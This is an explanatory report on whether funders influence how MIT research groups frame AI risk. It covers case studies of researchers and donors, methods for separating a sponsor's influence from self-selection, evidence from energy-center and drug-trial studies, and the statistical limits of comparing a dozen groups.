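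Buolamwini continued this work through the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit she founded, whose funders have included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The Media Lab's list of project funders for the year IBM joined also includes both foundations, but it doesn't match funders to projects, so it is unclear from the list whether any of that money reached her. Grants to the nonprofit may explain how widely the findings spread, but not why she began the research, because the grants came later.

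### Ghassemi's research on medical AI

A single paper from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group can have federal, foundation and company funding. One example is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang, Ghassemi and colleagues published in 2024. Software can often infer a patient's race, sex or age from a medical image, even when it was not designed to. The team examined whether diagnostic systems use this information as a shortcut, and whether removing the shortcut makes them fairer.

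The researchers trained systems on X-rays, skin images and eye images, and used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world to test how a system performed at a new hospital. The systems did use demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting for this could close the gap between groups of patients on data similar to the training data, but the improvement often disappeared on other data. The systems that were fairest in new places tended to be those that had learned the least about patients' demographics.

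The paper's funders included Google, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation program and two of the National Institutes of Health. The paper would count as corporate research if classified by Google's funding alone, and as civilian federal research if classified by the health institutes' funding alone. Several of the awards supported Judy Gichoya, a co-author at Emory University, so not all of the funders should be recorded as Ghassemi's.

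Ghassemi was writing about unequal care before she joined MIT's faculty in 2021, including a 2019 paper with Irene Chen and Peter Szolovits on whether AI could help reduce disparities in medical and mental health care. Her group's framing also varies from paper to paper, so recording one funder and one framing for the whole lab would hide these differences. The imaging study is about patients for whom software works less well than for others, while the group's comparison of language models with physicians was scored mostly as trustworthy AI.

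### The labor economists

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor were publishing on technology and inequality long before anyone funded them to study AI. In 1998 Acemoglu published a theory of why new technologies tend to favor skilled workers and increase wage inequality. The same year Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger published *Computing Inequality*, a study of whether computers had changed the labor market in favor of skilled workers.

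Their best-known shared funder, the James M. and Cathleen D. Stone Foundation, began supporting their work about 27 years later. It pays for research centers on inequality at several universities, including one at MIT on inequality and the future of work, which Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson direct. The foundation's subject matches the economists' almost exactly, but the dates make it very unlikely that its money prompted Acemoglu's and Autor's interest.

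The dates are less decisive for Johnson, who had written mostly about political institutions, financial crises and public spending on science. *Power and Progress*, Johnson's book with Acemoglu on how technology has enriched some people at the expense of others, came out in 2023, only about two years before the center. Johnson's interest more likely came from a long collaboration with Acemoglu than from a later gift.

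Autor has also held fellowships from Google and from Schmidt Sciences, whose AI2050 program has supported Dylan Hadfield-Menell's work on alignment. Autor was already optimistic about automation in 2015, when he argued that people overestimate how much work machines replace and overlook how much they make other work more valuable. In a 2024 essay, he argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more people do expert work. That argument presumably suits Google, but it may reflect his earlier optimism rather than Google's influence.

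The economists are useful for checking the categories as well as the funders. Lost work counts as near-term harm, but a paper about wages over the past 40 years may not mention any danger from AI, and Autor's essay is mainly about a benefit. An investigator should label each paper by its content and not assume that everything from a center on inequality describes a harm.

### Catastrophe money for fairness research

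Jaan Tallinn, the catastrophe-minded donor who supported Max Tegmark's group at MIT, has also supported research on fairness elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three examples:

- $75,000 in 2024 for FAccT, the conference on fairness at whose first meeting *Gender Shades* appeared
- $365,000 in 2024 for Emma Pierson at Berkeley, who studies inequality and health care
- $170,000 in 2025 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell

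Someone who labeled Tallinn an existential-risk donor and assumed that the people he funds write about extinction would probably get all three wrong.

The grants to Pierson and Wang came through a separate panel of reviewers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that the fund set up panels for fairness and for freedom in 2024 because it thought a consensus process could neglect values that people associate with one side of politics. The fund regards fairness as both a moral imperative in its own right and "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity". A donor can therefore fund research on discrimination partly out of concern about extinction, even if the researcher does not share that concern.

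The fairness panel, rather than the main one, recommended all of Pierson's $365,000 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) and all of Wang's $170,000 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The main reviewers may not have wanted to fund either researcher, or may have left them to the fairness panel. Either way, the money reached Pierson and Wang because Tallinn let people with different priorities recommend some of his grants. Two of the three fairness reviewers in 2025 were Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who had argued in their review of safety research that people can be committed to AI safety without worrying about extinction.

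The fairness panel recommended only $2.26 million of the $19.01 million in the 2024 round, or 12 percent, and $1.8 million of $34.33 million in 2025, or 5 percent. But in 2025 about $14.3 million, or 42 percent, went to applications that targeted fairness, most of which also targeted freedom. Applicants could flag their own applications for these panels by ticking a box, which takes almost no effort and doesn't change the paper. Still, many were evidently willing to connect their work with fairness once a donor asked about it.

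The FAccT grant came about differently. The fund's Initiative Committee recommended it, and that committee doesn't take applications, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, so the funder itself initiated the grant. Tallinn had already supported another conference, on AI, ethics and society, with $20,000 in 2020 and $38,000 in 2022.

None of this money went to the MIT researchers who write about near-term harm. The fund's list mentions MIT only in the entry for Tegmark's group, and Ghassemi, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson don't appear. The entry closest to the economists' work is $400,000 in 2024 for Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies how AI affects the economy and left MIT for Stanford in 2020. The closest parallel at MIT is Open Philanthropy's support for the AI Risk Repository, which covers discrimination as well as catastrophe.

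Tallinn, a donor concerned about catastrophe, has funded work on fairness, but his grants don't show how often such donors do so at MIT, or whether MIT's fairness researchers have ever asked them to. The grants to Pierson and Wang were for general support, so the stated terms didn't require either of them to mention extinction. Their papers over the next few years could show whether they start to do so anyway.

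## How to tell a sponsor's influence from a researcher's choice of sponsor

Funder and framing can match closely even if no sponsor has changed what anyone wrote. In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers who write about AI risk, 100 trained in alignment. Philanthropies worried about catastrophe fund 80 of those 100 and 20 of the others. Regardless of who funds them, 80 percent of the alignment-trained researchers and 10 percent of the others use the existential-risk framing.

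| Researchers using the existential-risk framing | Philanthropic money | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in alignment | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Trained in something else | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 42 percentage points, although the money has no effect on anyone. The gap exists only because alignment-trained researchers take most of the philanthropic money, and it disappears when we compare people with the same training.

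If the money did have an effect, the gap in the bottom row would be larger than that effect. For example, if a philanthropic grant made the framing 10 percentage points more likely in both halves, 76 percent of the philanthropy-funded researchers would use it, and the rest would stay at 24 percent. Someone who attributed the whole 52-point gap to the money would overstate its influence about fivefold.

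Comparing people with the same training requires accurate records of who trained in what. In the earlier case where money has no effect, suppose an investigator working from CVs misclassifies the training of 20 of the 100 people in each half, regardless of who funds them. Among those recorded as alignment-trained, the framing would appear in 76 percent of the philanthropy-funded researchers and 45 percent of the others. That leaves a false gap of 31 points, about three-quarters of the original one. Such mistakes are easy to make because a CV may list a physicist's degree but not the two years they spent reading about alignment.

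Correcting for researchers' training can also hide a donor's influence, because donors pay for training as well as research. Suppose that 40 of the 100 alignment-trained researchers would have trained in something else without a donor's fellowships. The donor would then have raised each of those 40 people's chance of using the framing from 10 percent to 80, which adds about 28 researchers who use it. A comparison of people with the same training would still find no effect. This matters at MIT because Open Philanthropy has paid for courses and a student club there.

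### Four tests and how each can fail

The simplest test is whether the framing or the funding came first. Funding can't have caused warnings that predate it, but it may have kept them going. A researcher who would have moved on to another subject by 2025, but stayed because a grant was up for renewal, will look consistent from year to year.

A more familiar problem is that researchers anticipate what funders want. The sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists in Germany and Australia for *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006) and found that they adapted to their funders, for example by choosing topics a funder had already set and avoiding risky research. Researchers who do this adapt before they apply, so comparing papers from before and after the award will miss some of the sponsor's influence. Interviews can uncover it, though most professors will be reluctant to admit that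 they changed an introduction to please a donor.

An experiment might work better. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academic researchers a hypothetical grant, randomly varied its terms, and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Someone could adapt this method by sending MIT researchers an imaginary call for proposals, randomly varying only the sponsor's name, and asking for the opening paragraph of an application. Because the name would be random, any average difference between the paragraphs would come from it. However, researchers might frame AI risk differently in their papers than in applications.

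A second approach is to compare papers by the same researcher under different funders, which holds training and temperament fixed. Its weakness is that researchers decide which grant pays for which paper. A professor may charge a paper about hospitals to the NIH and one about superintelligence to a philanthropy, but would have written both the same way if the grants were swapped.

Finding no difference between a professor's donor-funded and NSF-funded papers is just as hard to interpret. If the donor has changed how the professor thinks about AI, the change should appear in both sets of papers. They would then match, as they would if the donor had changed nothing.

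The sudden arrival or exit of a funder gives better evidence, as long as the funder's reasons had nothing to do with the researchers. The federal changes of 2025 are the most promising case at MIT. Another case is the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to work on catastrophic risk, which collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, through no fault of its grantees. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so researchers were about to rethink AI risk whether or not they had lost FTX money.

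Losing money also changes who is in the lab. Tham (2020) studied NIH grants that were renewed late. Over the two years around the delay, affected labs cut their spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point, mostly by reducing their total payroll. If the postdoc who wrote a lab's introductions leaves, the framing may change without anyone changing their mind. The cuts were smaller when the scientist had other grants. Most of the MIT group leaders considered here have several sponsors, so they may hardly react to losing one.

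The last test uses applicants whom the funder turned down. Suppose a funder scores 100 applications and funds the top 30. Applicants ranked 26th to 30th are probably much like those ranked 31st to 35th, so if the two groups later framed AI risk differently, that would be decent evidence of influence, although the comparison would include only ten people. Funders also rarely publish their rejections, and some rejected applicants will find similar funding elsewhere.

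Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones has a less obvious flaw. If people adopt a funder's language in order to apply, both groups have already adopted it, and the comparison will miss the effect. It can measure how receiving the money affects framing, but not how hoping for it does, and the second effect may well be larger.

### MIT's energy center

The closest thing to a direct test at MIT concerns natural gas, not AI. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) examined 26 energy centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The study used the program VADER to score the sentiment of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. Centers with heavy fossil fuel funding were more positive about natural gas than about renewables such as wind and hydropower, and about as positive about gas as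 the gas industry's associations were. Centers less dependent on this funding were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

Almond and his colleagues single out the MIT Energy Initiative, along with centers at Columbia and Stanford, for especially large oil and gas donations. But their result is for those centers as a group, and they don't give a separate result for MIT's reports.

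The strongest criticism comes from two people with a stake in the answer. Jason Bordoff works at the Columbia center, and Geoffrey Heal, like Almond, is at Columbia. In *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so a sentence about how happy everyone is to be rid of natural gas would count as favorable to it. They used ChatGPT to classify the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from the Columbia center. ChatGPT rated 24 percent of them positive and 65 percent neutral, while VADER rated 68 percent positive.

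About a third of those "sentences" were actually page headers, references and jumbled columns, and VADER scored almost 80 percent of them as positive. Removing them lowers VADER's positive share only from 68 percent to about 62. Most of the disagreement comes from what the two programs measure.

That criticism is convincing about the tool but much less so about the comparison between centers. Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own center. If ChatGPT also rated far fewer sentences from the other 25 as positive, the gap between heavily funded centers and the rest could remain. The tool can explain the gap only if it errs more for some centers than for others. It might, because the Columbia center writes a lot about markets and geopolitics, while many of the comparison centers concentrate on climate change. A report on Russian gas exports will discuss gas differently from a report on methane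 leaks, regardless of who paid for them. Neither percentage comes from human readers, who could settle the matter by rating a few hundred sentences.

Bordoff and Heal also note that the centers with less fossil-fuel funding were more favorable toward oil, even though most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas. A defender of the original study could reply that companies hoped to present gas, not oil, as a cleaner "transition" fuel. That may be right, but the hypothesis would then fit either result for oil, so the oil result gives it little support.

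Bordoff and Heal (2025) acknowledge in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* that Almond and his colleagues did not claim to have shown cause and effect. The dispute continues, and a further paper that went online in September 2025 again concludes that the data don't show funding influencing the Columbia center's research. Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025) links to that paper.

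Almond and his colleagues also found that heavily funded centers wrote more positively when they mentioned companies that funded them. Differences in subject matter between centers are less of a problem for this finding than for the headline result, although polite thanks to a partner could produce some of it. An investigator could run a similar check for AI by testing whether papers from the MIT-IBM lab describe IBM's models more favorably than other companies' models. This would measure favoritism toward a sponsor, not which danger a paper presents, but it might detect influence that the three framings miss.

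The study also confirms that funding records are poor, since only 23 percent of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centers published from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged a funder. About 60 percent of machine learning papers name one, so the AI version of the study would be easier in this respect.

### What it costs to move a scientist

Scientists mostly don't follow money from topic to topic, though we would expect them to if sponsors changed researchers' minds easily. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists respond when the NIH sets money aside for a particular subject. He measured how similar each call for applications was to a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

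Similarity to a funding call's topic affected whether scientists applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the boost to the chance of applying was about 100 times larger for scientists in the top percentile of similarity than for those at the 80th. This is large-scale evidence of self-selection, since a call mainly attracts people whose work is already close to its topic.

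The NIH would have to offer a scientist about four times as much money to persuade them to move by one standard deviation of similarity. The abstract of an early version of the paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. The move is small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, spread over two standard deviations, are a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a monkey trial of a vaccine against the simian relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

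By this standard, most catastrophe-focused grants at MIT, such as the $10,000 a year for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group, are too small to have led a researcher to change subject. The exception is FutureTech's 2022 grant, which averaged $3.3 million a year, though it funded a whole lab rather than one scientist's change of direction.

Getting a researcher to change topic probably takes less money in AI than in biomedicine. Part of the cost in biomedicine is equipment, and single instruments often cost more than $100,000. A computer scientist who changes topic may need little more than different data. Replacing "reliable" with "safe" in an abstract costs nothing, so we can learn a good deal from Myers's estimate about whether sponsors change topics, but very little about whether they change framings.

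Funding does seem to shift what its recipients study. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won clean-energy grants with similar scientists who did not. Afterward, the winners' research moved closer to the grant's topic than the others' did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that is modeled on DARPA and deliberately tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for general NSF calls.

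This is compatible with Myers. Scientists mostly apply for what they already do, and those who win then move somewhat further in the sponsor's direction. The matching is imperfect because a scientist who already planned to switch to clean energy is more likely to apply for a clean-energy grant. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, we should look for influence first in DARPA's programs on specific problems, then in gifts for general support.

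Sponsors may influence project descriptions more than published papers. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union and NIH programs and concludes that they clearly reshaped the descriptions of funded projects but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. This supports coding MIT's grant summaries separately from its papers.

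### What drug trials can teach

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsorship is correlated with results, because it has thousands of similar experiments with different sponsors. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, draws on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

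Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results favorable to the sponsor's product (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). If 50 of every 100 independent trials favored a drug, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials to favor it.

The review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies (interval 0.70 to 0.98). This is closer to our question than the review's better-known result, because researchers use the conclusion to say what their data mean, much as they use the introduction to say why the work matters. It is evidence that sponsorship is associated with how researchers describe their work as well as with what they find, but it comes from only six papers and the interval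 nearly reaches 1.

None of this separates influence from selection, since companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same antidepressants or antipsychotics under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's drug Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

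Across all the drugs, a medicine looked 49 percent (0.17 standard deviations) more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement. Most of the difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

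There was also selection, since companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker ones to compare them with. Both of the competing explanations were therefore true, and measuring them separately required a data set built for that purpose.

The AI equivalent of publication bias would be a sponsor promoting only the three papers it likes out of a group's ten, or a professor quietly dropping a project that a company would dislike. To detect this, an investigator would need a list of all the projects a lab started, including those it never published. The MIT-IBM lab has counted the projects it funded, so such a list presumably exists.

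Other parts of the comparison with drug trials apply poorly to AI research. AI sponsors have no obvious equivalent of a drug they want to win. A donor worried about extinction, for example, might prefer a sober paper on reliability to an alarming one that computer scientists would ignore. Trials also have standard outcomes, whereas two people classifying the same abstract may disagree about which danger it describes. AI research has no counterpart to testing the same two drugs 17 times. The closest example at MIT is the pair of papers on backdoor attacks, which had different sets of funders but the same framing.

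### Other things that might predict the framing

We should check whether something else predicts a researcher's framing better than the funder does. The 200 imaginary researchers show how. With no information, the best guess is that a researcher does not use the existential-risk framing, which is right for 110 of the 200 (55 percent). Knowing only the funder raises the number of correct guesses to 142 (71 percent), and knowing only the training raises it to 170 (85 percent). Learning the funder as well as the training doesn't improve on that, so the funder is useful only when the training is unknown.

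Academic discipline may predict how researchers frame AI risk better than their funding does. At MIT, the researchers who study medical data write about patients, the labor economists write about jobs, and the people who attack image classifiers write about attacks. Max Tegmark is an exception, since nobody would guess from a physics appointment that his papers will mention superintelligence. At FutureTech, discipline predicts the framing and the funder doesn't, because an economist funded by a sponsor concerned with catastrophic risk still wrote mostly about economics.

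The best recent evidence on whether researchers' disciplines predict their views of AI risk is mixed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics and surveyed 93 about four dangers, including human extinction and biased decisions. Technical, social and governance researchers closely agreed on how serious each danger was, although governance researchers thought the dangers were more imminent.

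For serious current dangers, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated studies of human subjects 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers had the same preference, but it was 0.32 points weaker. So discipline may affect how researchers study a danger more than which danger worries them.

The agreement among survey respondents may be weak evidence because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. People who attend it already care about these dangers, which could explain why they agree. A survey also records beliefs, and a researcher who privately fears extinction may still open a paper with a different topic.

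In one interview, a doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to beat benchmarks and build human-level AI. The student planned to include topics that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. An outsider who found no social concerns in that student's abstracts might attribute their absence to a sponsor, when the pressure came from the adviser. Several other interviewees said that mentors or institutions had discouraged or undervalued research with human subjects.

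Doctoral students learn skills, but they also need their adviser's approval, pick up their lab's habits and are often supported by their adviser's funders. Hadfield-Menell's training at Berkeley predicts his early papers better than any grant he received at MIT, though Open Philanthropy also funded his adviser's Berkeley center.

The influence of co-authors may be the hardest to separate from that of funders. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay inside either the safety or the ethics camp, so a paper's framing may reflect what its authors have in common. In medicine, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Trials with an author from industry favored the sponsor in 91.5 percent of cases, compared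 with 79 percent without one. The odds ratio was 2.9 for both. Industry authorship predicted a favorable result about as well as industry-only funding did, and presumably many trials had both.

IBM supplies both money and co-authors to the MIT-IBM lab, so a useful comparison would include papers that MIT researchers wrote with IBM staff but with funding from another source.

### The MIT groups side by side

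The table applies these tests to the eleven MIT groups and laboratories. "(?)" marks a cell based on little evidence, such as a handful of papers, a funder's own description or an incomplete list of grants. "Selection" covers both funder selection and self-selection, which can't be distinguished by dates.

| Group | Main known funders | Main framing | Which came first | Explanation that fits best |
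|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Jaan Tallinn (?) | Existential risk in recent papers (?) | Public warnings before the money; research papers at about the same time (?) | Selection, perhaps with some influence on the papers (?) |
| Hadfield-Menell | Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences (?) | Loss of control at first, now mixed (?) | Framing | Selection |
| Esvelt | Open Philanthropy, DARPA (?) | Existential risk, from engineered pandemics | Framing; the work on chatbots came after the money | Selection, with influence on the amount of teaching (?) |
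| FutureTech | Open Philanthropy | Mostly economics, outside the three framings | Economics before the money; work on AI risk after it | Growth, perhaps with influence on topics (?) |
| Madry's robustness research | NSF, DARPA, Google, Open Philanthropy | Trustworthy AI | Framing, for DARPA and Open Philanthropy; unclear for the others (?) | Common cause: computer science (?) |
| MIT-IBM lab | IBM and member companies | No danger stated, or trustworthy AI (?) | Both began with the lab (?) | Influence on topics; unclear for framing (?) |
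| Media Lab | Member companies, foundations | Varies; near-term harm in *Gender Shades* (?) | Unclear (?) | No match in the best-known case |
| Air Force accelerator | Air Force | No danger stated, or trustworthy AI (?) | Unclear (?) | Common cause or selection (?) |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Department of Defense | Trustworthy AI (?) | Unclear (?) | Unclear (?) |
| Ghassemi | NIH, foundations, Google (?) | Near-term harm and trustworthy AI (?) | Framing before MIT; earlier funders unclear (?) | Common cause: medical data (?) |
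| Labor economists | Stone Foundation (?) | Near-term harm, or no danger stated (?) | Framing, for Acemoglu and Autor | Selection |

The best-supported dates in the table are for individual professors who have long publication records and whose donors publish their grants. The evidence is weakest for the corporate and defense laboratories, where the sponsor helped create the program and has employees inside it. Those are also the places where a sponsor has the most opportunity to influence what people write. The table could therefore make selection look more common than it is, because selection is easier to document.

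### Why a dozen groups are too few

Even a complete table would be a weak basis for statistics, including one that most people would say showed a strong pattern. An example would be a table of 12 groups in which five of the six with catastrophic-risk funding used the existential-risk framing, but only one of the six without such funding did.

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 groups have the framing. In 36 of them, five of the six are groups with catastrophe money, and in one of them all six are. Doubling the total counts equally lopsided splits in the other direction:

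p = 2 × (36 + 1) / 924 = 0.08

This result would not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. But changing one group's label would change the p-value a lot. It would be 0.015 if all six groups with catastrophe money had the framing and 0.24 if only four did, so the result depends on how the most ambiguous group is coded.

The test would also miss a real link most of the time. If groups with catastrophe-focused funding had a five in six chance of using the framing and the others had a one in six chance, a study of 12 groups would reach significance about 38 percent of the time. If a study of 24 groups observed those same proportions, the p-value would be 0.003.

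The Effexor trials have the same problem. The gap between 12 successes in 14 trials and one success in three trials is large, but the p-value is 0.12. Oostrom's result is persuasive because it combines many pairs of drugs.

The result for the real MIT groups is just as sensitive to labeling. Four of the eleven have catastrophe donors as their best-documented funders: Tegmark's, Hadfield-Menell's, Kevin Esvelt's and FutureTech. If we count the first three, and none of the other eight, as framing AI risk as existential, the p-value is 0.02. If we label Hadfield-Menell's group by his recent papers instead, it becomes 0.11. If we keep his group's original label but count Aleksander Madry's group as funded by catastrophe donors, because it also had an Open Philanthropy grant, it becomes 0.06. All three choices are defensible. The groups are also on the list because people already know them for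 their views or their sponsors, so none of the three p-values applies to MIT as a whole.

Counting papers instead of groups helps less than one might hope, because papers from the same lab resemble each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent papers that a sample is worth:

effective number = (groups × papers per group) / (1 + (papers per group − 1) × r)

Here r is how strongly papers from the same group resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical framing. With 12 groups, 50 papers each and r = 0.5, the 600 papers provide only about as much information as 24 independent papers. Collecting 500 papers from each group would leave that number at about 24, so the investigator would need more groups. MIT doesn't have many more that write about AI risk, so a fair test of the funders' influence would have to include groups from other universities, matched by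 discipline and training.
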